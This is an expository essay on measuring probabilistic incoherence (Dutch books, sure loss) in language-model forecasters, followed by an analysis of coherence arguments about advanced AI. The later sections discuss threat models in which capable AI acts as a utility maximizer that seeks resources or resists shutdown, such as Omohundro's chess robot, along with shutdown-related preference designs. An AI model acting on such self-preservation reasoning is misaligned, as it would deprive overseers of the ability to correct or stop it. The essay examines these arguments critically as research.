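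Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The sure profit against it averaged 0.002, or 20 cents per $100 staked, and reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. Across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

A bettor could make a profit of 0.2 from someone with credence 0.7 in both a statement and its negation. That is a little less than the 0.25 a bettor could make from a forecaster who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions. This forecaster's credences in the four ranges would add up to 2.

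The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The rankings by sure profit and by Brier score were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so 100 stock-days are too few to separate most forecasters by accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different sure profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. Some of the newer models may also have seen the outcomes during training, which could improve their Brier scores.

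Questions that linked several events produced more incoherence. Adding questions about how two stocks would move together raised the sure profit, but extra questions can never lower it, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about the ranges for one stock and four about combinations of a range for that stock with a range for another. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations divided up a single range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination involved a different range, so their probabilities had no required sum. The average sure profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

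### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

A model's coherence could vary greatly with what else was in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried significantly increased the sure profit against GPT-OSS-120B, and some increased it about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one saying that the person's gut feeling was a probability of around 70 percent.

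A number in the prompt could make a model's answers incoherent by pulling them toward it. Suppose a model would give 0.16 to an event and 0.84 to its negation, but the number pulls each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The answers become 0.214 and 0.826. Each looks reasonable alone, but they add up to 1.04, so a bettor can make 0.02 per unit of stake.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and then apply judgment made it much less coherent. A news headline about the company also made it less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question reduced incoherence only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions.

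Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. This suggests that GPT-OSS-120B can make its probabilities fit together when the questions are asked together, but Andrews and Sarkar tested this on no other model, and others may behave differently. For people, Collins and colleagues treat easy coherence as a drawback, because it removes a clue about who knows the subject. For someone who only wants probabilities that agree, asking the questions together is an easy solution.

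### Does repairing the answers help?

An earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models' forecasts on small groups of questions obeyed ten logical relations. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, are long out of date, but its scoring method and its attempt to repair the inconsistencies are still instructive.

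They treated a model's probabilities as opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to r gains ln(r/p) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The score is the most a trader can be certain to gain. If the prices of q and not-q are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader does best to move them to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns one cent whether or not q is true. If the prices are 0.89 and 0.01, the trader can be sure of almost six cents. The sum of the prices is wrong by 0.1 in both cases, and the neutral measures treat them as equally incoherent.

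Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with the models' Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites and on questions based on news articles. Across all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, respectively. The most informative check tested whether a model's credence in P, multiplied by its credence in Q given P, equaled its credence in "P and Q". Its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. As with Karvetski's students, a model can pass the negation check by always answering 0.5, but it then fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

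These correlations come from a small number of models, and models that do better on one task tend to do better on others. Even the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

The researchers then built a forecaster that repaired its answers. For each question, the program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, found the consistent prices that the best trader would choose, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the answers more consistent on the check that the program used, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

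This result is compatible with the theorem that a repair always improves accuracy, because the theorem covers the total score for the whole group of questions, while the program kept only one answer. Suppose a repair moves q from 0.5 to 0.45 and not-q from 0.6 to 0.55. If q is true, the answer about q gets worse and the answer about not-q improves by slightly more, but the program discards the answer about not-q.

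Dragonevskiy's repair experiment also had mixed results. Moving a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones raised the share of correct answers from 53 to 61 percent for pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50 to 47 percent for pairs of two wordings of the same claim.

### Separate chats and single conversations

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared asking models questions in separate chats with asking the same questions in one dialogue. They wrote 30 sets of questions about real events, ten for each of three tests. One test put the same question in two wordings, another asked about an event and its negation, and the third asked about six thresholds for a quantity, such as the share of a territory that an army would control. In separate chats, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model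 and test. In a single dialogue, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues recorded only whether a Dutch book existed, not how large it was, because a bettor can make the profit as large as they like by raising all the stakes. Dividing the profit by the total stake solves this problem, and by that measure one of their examples is four times as large as another. Gemini gave a 50 percent chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55 percent to someone else winning, so a bettor can make 2.5 cents per dollar staked. It gave a 60 percent chance to Russia controlling at least 70 percent of the Donbas on a certain date, but 80 percent to Russia controlling at least 75 percent of it, so a bettor can make 10 cents per dollar staked.

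The counts for different tests are also hard to compare, because the test with six thresholds has 15 pairs that could be in the wrong order, while the other tests have only one pair each.

Language models don't always make the same mistakes as people. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 50 English examples, and the worst of the five models did so in 10 percent of them. But when a probability should have only risen or only fallen as some quantity increased, each of the five models reversed direction in 28 to 33 percent of cases.

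### Newer models

Some of the newest models are considerably more coherent than these results suggest. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the law of total probability. In one example, several sources of uncertain reliability have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Given their track records, there is a 0.258 chance that one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

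0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call. If a model gave the right answers for the parts but 0.40 for the overall chance, a bettor could sell it a $1 bet on closure for 40 cents and buy back an equivalent set of bets for 30.7 cents. The set consists of a $1 bet on closure conditional on each kind of paper, plus small bets on which kind it is that cover the conditional prices.

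The table gives the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its parts. The unit is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap remained after removing random variation between wordings. This estimate weights large gaps more heavily, so it can exceed the average gap.

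| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

For the two most coherent models, the average gap is less than two percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap. Averaging several answers should reduce GLM's, which comes mostly from changes in wording, but most of Gemini's remains. The figures for the persistent gap are rough because they come from only 57 items, and the true value for Claude Opus 5.5 could be as high as 0.14.

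The gaps were close to zero on simple calculations where the prompt gave every number. Most models had larger gaps on claims with several parts, even when the prompt gave every number, and the gaps were largest when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. On such claims, Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, which resembles the human conjunction effect, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

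Longer reasoning didn't help, even when Potash compared different wordings of the same question. (Having some reasoning may still matter a great deal. Filbry and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode greatly improved how it updated on evidence.)

Large gaps were a good sign of error. For each model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a gap below 0.1. But we can't tell from the gap which answer to change. When the gap was large, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini, but only 28 percent of the time for Haiku.

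### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried to remove incoherence by training, and first measured it in four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' credences were read from the probabilities they gave to the first token of each possible answer. The median sure loss was at most 0.024 per unit of stake, which was small enough to abandon the project under the plan written before the experiment.

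But the median doesn't show that losses were large in some cases. A bettor who traded on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question could make an average of 0.15 per unit of stake against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.06 against the 7-billion one. Losses were even larger for claims paired with their negations in one format, where the smallest model's median loss was 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The 7-billion model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but had median losses above 0.4 on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

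Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for the differences between formats. Suppose 70 percent of the formal texts in a training set assert some claim, and 70 percent of the informal ones deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a credence of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 30 cents and sell the same bet for 70, for a profit of 40 cents. More text of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because training to predict text never compares the two answers. The explanation fits what the small models did, but that doesn't prove it's the cause.

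In the training experiments, the model's penalty included the most profit a bettor could make from a pair of the model's answers, either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's sure losses per unit of stake on claims not used in training.

| Training | Claim and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
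| Known facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and a Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts and the bettor's profit | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor's profit | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Without the Brier penalty, the bettor's profit almost disappeared on negations, but two of the four runs produced useless models. A model can avoid losing to a bettor by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme answers that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. Training led to both outcomes, and in these runs the model's accuracy on simple chains of comparisons fell to chance.

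The Brier penalty scores the model's answers to claims whose truth is known, so training rewards accuracy as well as consistency. With the penalty, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Average accuracy on new facts was 85 percent, compared with 83 percent after training on facts alone. The penalty by itself more than halved the loss on negations but did not reduce the differences between formats, so the bettor was responsible for reducing those differences.

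The model might have learned only to recognize the phrase used for negation in training. Dragonevskiy tested this on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, with a phrase it hadn't seen. Its median loss rose from almost zero to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a version trained without the bettor, so most of the improvement carried over to the new wording.

A low sure loss is a less encouraging sign in the larger Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters. Before any of this training, it gave answers close to 0 or 1 on almost every type of question. Someone who is certain that one mountain is higher than another, and certain that the opposite claim is false, is perfectly coherent even if they guessed. Larger models therefore looked more coherent partly because they were more confident. This isn't true of every model. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, was much more confident about real things than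 about invented ones.

### Are the answers an agent's credences?

All these studies treat a model's answers as prices at which it would bet, but none offered a model an actual trade. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the answers may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Zhou's finding that models don't work harder for the rewards they say they prefer gives some reason for doubt.

Simple technical faults can also look like incoherence. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, a Cyrillic letter that labeled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers. Another format, with numbered options, gave credences almost unrelated to those from the other two formats.

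In some uses, though, a system acts directly on the stated probability. A company might send a customer's message to the billing department whenever a model's stated probability that the customer is asking for a refund is above some threshold, whether or not the model "really" believes that number. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* cites an audit of a commercial model built for such decisions, where the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average.

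It is also unclear whether separate sessions of a model belong to one agent. If one economist gave an event a probability of 0.50 and another with the same training gave its negation 0.55, we would not call either of them incoherent. One could say the same about two sessions of a model, because they share no memory of each other's answers. Tests by Andrews and Sarkar and by Filbry and colleagues found far less incoherence within a single conversation. An AI system that can see its own open bets might also avoid most Dutch books.

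A company that lets many copies of a model trade from one account, however, can lose money when their answers conflict. A bettor who found Gemini's two answers about the Donbas could buy a $1,000 bet from one copy for $600 and sell a $1,000 bet to another for $800. Each price would be fair according to that copy's answer, but the company would lose at least $200.

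## Do coherence arguments about capable AI survive approximation?

Some AI researchers use Dutch books and money pumps to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable agent won't keep losing resources for certain.
2. An agent that avoids such losses acts as if it maximizes expected utility, for some probabilities and some utility function.
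3. A capable agent will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility.

The conclusion matters because a maximizer may be dangerous even if its goal seems harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions, protect themselves and acquire resources. In his example, a robot built only to win chess games resists being turned off because it can't win games while off.

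*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) illustrates the second premise with Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving lives. Suppose Robert spends $3 million on a program that saves five lives and turns down one that would save six for the same money. He could have saved one more life, and no single price per life fits both decisions. If no other way of spending his budget would save more lives, some price does fit all his decisions, at least when he can divide the programs into small enough pieces.

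Robert's example also has an approximate version. If moving money between programs could never save more than 1 percent more lives per dollar, a single price per life fits his decisions to within about 1 percent. Real agents need a version like this because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, as Yudkowsky concedes, and the language models that researchers have tested all fall short of it. Yudkowsky adds that a powerful AI will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, "at least approximately", if we can't see it wasting anything.

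The approximate argument needs a bound that the original leaves out. Its second premise becomes that if an agent's losses stay below ε, its behavior is within f(ε) of some maximizer's, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. Without such an f, an agent could lose almost nothing and still behave unlike any maximizer.

### From small losses to good decisions

For credences in a fixed, finite set of propositions, De Bona and Finger's theorem gives an exact f, because the largest sure loss equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences. But the argument is about actions, so we need to know how that distance affects an agent's decisions.

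Suppose an agent has a credence c(w) in each possible world w, and each action a has a utility u(a, w) between 0 and 1. The agent picks the action with the highest total of c(w) × u(a, w). Let p be a coherent assignment at L1 distance d from c, and let b be the best action according to p. By the agent's own reckoning, a is at least as good as b. The expected utility that the agent gives up, according to p, is therefore at most

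Σ (p(w) − c(w)) × (u(b, w) − u(a, w)) ≤ Σ |p(w) − c(w)| = d.

The inequality holds because the utilities of two actions can't differ by more than 1 in any world. If the agent also miscalculates and picks an action up to η worse than the best by its own credences, the limit becomes d + η.

We can now combine this with the theorem. If a bettor limited to $1 on each world can't be certain of winning more than 1 cent, some coherent assignment is within 0.01 of the agent's credences by L1 distance. Judged by that one assignment, each of the agent's decisions falls at most 0.01 short of the highest available expected utility. So a nearly unexploitable agent is nearly as good at getting what it wants as an expected-utility maximizer that uses that assignment.

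A nearly coherent agent may still act completely differently from a coherent agent with similar credences. Suppose a rescue team has one boat and must search either east or west of an island. The team has credence 0.506 that the missing crew is to the east and 0.504 that it is to the west, which add up to 0.01 too much. The team goes east. Credences of 0.496 for east and 0.504 for west are coherent and, measured by total absolute difference, as close to the team's as any coherent credences can be, but a team that held them would go west. By those coherent credences, the expected loss from going east is only 0.008 of the value of a rescue, yet anyone who used them to predict the boat's direction would be wrong.

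The bound can also be far too pessimistic. An agent that gives each of 1,000 equally likely lottery tickets credence 0.002 instead of 0.001 is at an L1 distance of 1 from coherence, so the bound is uninformative. Doubling every weight doesn't change which action has the highest weighted total, so the agent chooses exactly as a coherent agent would and loses money only if it uses its credences as prices.

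This is the best case for the approximate argument, but it assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove, namely that the agent has a utility function and weights utilities by its credences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) makes the same complaint about Dutch books in general, which constrain an agent's credences but not its preferences.

### When every swap has a price

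A similar result holds for preferences between gambles, if the agent has a definite price for swapping one gamble for another. Yudkowsky uses a version of a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. The second choice is a coin toss for the chance to play the first, so no utility function fits both answers. A trader can start someone with A in the second choice, charge a penny to switch to B, toss the coin, and, if the game goes ahead, charge another penny to switch back to A.

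To see how far this person is from a maximizer, we need to know how much they would pay to switch. Let $5 million be worth 1 and getting nothing be worth 0, and suppose a fee lowers the value of every outcome by the same amount. The person would pay up to 0.01 to switch to B before the toss and up to 0.04 to switch back after it. Since the second switch happens half the time, the trader can make up to 0.03 on average from 1.5 switches, or 0.02 per switch.

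A maximizer who values $1 million at 0.92 would pay 0.02 to switch back after the toss, and would have to be paid 0.01 to switch before it. Both of the person's prices are too high by exactly 0.02, which is also the trader's average profit per switch. No other value for $1 million makes the larger of the two errors smaller.

The match follows from the duality behind De Bona and Finger's theorem, which applies again because a maximizer's price for a swap is a difference between two expected utilities and so is linear in the utilities. For any finite list of swaps, each with one price at which the agent would trade in either direction, the largest pricing error under the best-fitting utility function equals the most that a trader can make per swap on average while leaving the agent's chances of every outcome unchanged. In this setting, f(ε) = ε.

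Approximation even removes one difficulty with the original argument. The standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derives expected utility from four axioms, and one of them, continuity, forbids treating any outcome as infinitely bad. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a full money pump for each of the axioms except continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales describes the closest thing to a pump for continuity, which targets an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome. The agent isn't certain to lose anything by its own standards, because paying does reduce the risk.

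No ordinary utility function fits this agent exactly, but if it never faces a risk smaller than one in a billion, it behaves just like a maximizer that counts the outcome as slightly worse than losing $10 million. Breaking the continuity axiom makes no practical difference over any finite list of choices.

### When some swaps have no price

The completeness axiom is harder to do without. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out another possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have a preferential gap.

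*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why no utility function fits such preferences, using the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, so the person would not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Thornley found that none of the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for the second premise supports it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey start from axioms about preferences and are not about losses. Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about avoiding dominated strategies, meaning those that are worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

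In the discussion of Thornley's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem to show that such results exist. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and that never pays a positive total over a cycle of moves. If this agent would pay to move from state A to state B and from B to C, it must require payment to move from C back to A. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move already assumes completeness. By the end, he and Thornley agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left out an assumption.

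There is a money pump for completeness too. An agent with no preference between the album and the egg, with or without a dollar, can swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. But its preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley suggests blocking the pump with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album after giving up the egg and a dollar. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference.

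Gustafsson nevertheless defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. His arguments assume that rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because it requires two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options to choose differently if one of them once turned down something better. This is a reasonable objection to the policy as an ideal of rationality, but it gives less reason to predict that AI won't follow the policy, since a machine with a memory could easily do so. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so doubts about completeness affect them too.

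*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turned the policy into a precise rule for decisions with several steps. At each step, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and follows one that wasn't already worse than another of them. Petersen proves that agents with gaps in their preferences can use this rule to avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains, even under uncertainty, as long as those preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

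Suppose someone will pay the agent $1,000 to swap the egg for the album and another $1,000 to swap back, and neither payment is enough to make it prefer the swap. If the agent foresees both offers, the rule forbids keeping only the egg, because accepting both would leave it with the egg and $2,000. It must end up with either that or the album and $1,000. If the first offer comes as a surprise, the agent might refuse it and never receive the second.

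Critics worry that such an agent would come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule heads for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have headed for the water. Choices among options that the agent hadn't known about can narrow its later behavior, but Petersen proves that some gaps always remain. One critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this merely moves all the narrowing to the first step, when the agent picks its plan. The critic is right about what an observer would see in a single run, since a suitable maximizer could have followed the same plan, but the two agents would still differ in what else they would have been willing to do.

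A weaker version of the result holds for agents with gaps if we can describe each gap as a range of prices, like the one between a bettor's buying and selling prices. When no trader can make more than ε per swap, some utility function gives every swap a price inside the agent's range or at most ε outside it. If the gaps are only a few cents wide, this is nearly as good as the result for agents without gaps. But the agent with the egg has a range of $2,000, from paying $1,000 for the album to demanding $1,000 to take it, and very different maximizers fit inside that range.

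The range can also be unlimited. Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will willingly shut down when someone presses a button. If no payment could make a system prefer running to being shut down, or the reverse, its choices are compatible both with a maximizer that would give up almost anything to keep running and with one that would give up almost anything to stop. The system avoids a sure loss, but we still can't predict what it would do to prevent or cause its own shutdown, which is the behavior we care about most.

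### What pressure toward coherence removes

The first premise also needs a reason to expect losses to become small. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with competition, which gives rivals an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its resources. He recognizes that markets and evolution can correct only the faults that competitors are exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to go further by examining its own design and removing every vulnerability it can without using too many resources.

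Repairing a fault is worthwhile only if nL is greater than C, where L is the loss each time someone exploits the fault, n is the number of times this happens over the system's life, and C is the cost of the repair. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays an extra dollar a week for nothing. A $500 repair would take almost ten years to pay for itself with one user. But if a million people use the assistant, the same fault costs them $52 million a year, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it.

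Even then, pressure limits the loss from each fault, but not the total. If a system has 10,000 separate faults that each cost it $40 and would each cost $50 to repair, it loses $400,000 but has no reason to fix any single fault. Omohundro would answer with a general repair, since he argues that storing preferences as a utility function takes few resources and rules out every circular preference at once. This is plausible for a program that makes simple trades, but much less so for a system whose preferences concern everything people might ask it to do.

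Bettors must also be able to exploit the agent's faults. If an agent gives each ticket in a large lottery credence 0 of winning, rivals who can combine only a few bets will never correct it. It will look coherent to them, in the sense Yudkowsky describes, no matter how much a stronger bettor could take from it.

Bales doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation entirely, observing that successful institutions often don't. Suppose a board of three votes on options X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences. Companies still decide by majority vote despite strong competition, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

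He also thinks full coherence would protect an AI less than it seems. Fraudsters, better-informed investors and armed states can take resources even from people with consistent preferences. A developer with limited time might do better to teach a system about finance than to remove the last few cycles from its preferences.

An incoherent AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to give it the same cyclic preferences. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A rather than C. The designer prefers C, so it regards this as paying for a worse outcome.

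These points count heavily against the claim that capable AI will be perfectly unexploitable, but less heavily against the approximate premise. Bales himself accepts that AI may come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations that arise often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

Grace defends this weaker claim. She describes three ways incoherence could create pressure for change: the agent may want to reform itself, its makers may want to improve it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. She accepts that these forces may be weak, since hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people coherent. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that being exploitable doesn't by itself make a system want to become a maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the pressure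 applies only to things that have preferences.

Developers can themselves create pressure for a model to be coherent by training it against a bettor, as Dragonevskiy did, but this pressure applies only to the kinds of incoherence that the training includes.

### Does coherence imply a goal?

Shah accepts that an agent might come to maximize expected utility, but denies that we can predict its behavior from this. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. The agent maximizes this function perfectly. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground is a maximizer in this sense, so we can't infer that an AI will seek resources or resist shutdown from the fact that it will be a maximizer.

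The same construction makes the approximate argument trivial. If every pattern of behavior exactly fits some utility function, then every agent is at distance zero from a maximizer, however much money it loses. Someone who pays a penny at each step to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple might value a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock, and an apple at two. We can say this person has lost something only if we assume they don't care when they have each item.

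Defenders therefore restrict the utility functions, for example by requiring that utility depend on outcomes, such as how much fruit or money the agent ends up with, and not on the route it took. Yudkowsky makes this assumption in his examples, in which Robert cares about lives saved and a fruit trader cares about fruit. With this restriction, the distances in the earlier results are meaningful again, and a cycle is wasteful.

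Another restriction is simplicity. If the twitching creature sees one yes-or-no signal per second, after five minutes it could have any of 2³⁰⁰ histories, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A utility function that lists an arbitrary twitch for each history couldn't fit inside any physical machine. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Simplicity might provide that connection, though it doesn't exclude every harmless case. For example, "always choose the option labeled A" is a very simple rule that doesn't lead to wealth or power.

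Grace has a different reply, based on what happens inside the agent. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, so neither will let the car move. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple settles the argument. Similarly, a twitching creature with conflicting preferences might reform them, and she thinks it would be more likely to pursue a consistent version of what it already wanted than to develop a taste for twitching.

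This is a claim about probability, so Shah's construction doesn't refute it. It assumes that the AI has preferences about outcomes, which Shah thinks is plausible for reasons unrelated to coherence. Developers already train models by rewarding correct answers and working code, which gives that assumption some support. But rewarding a model for results doesn't guarantee that it cares about them, and only evidence about a trained model can settle how far its preferences concern the state of the world.
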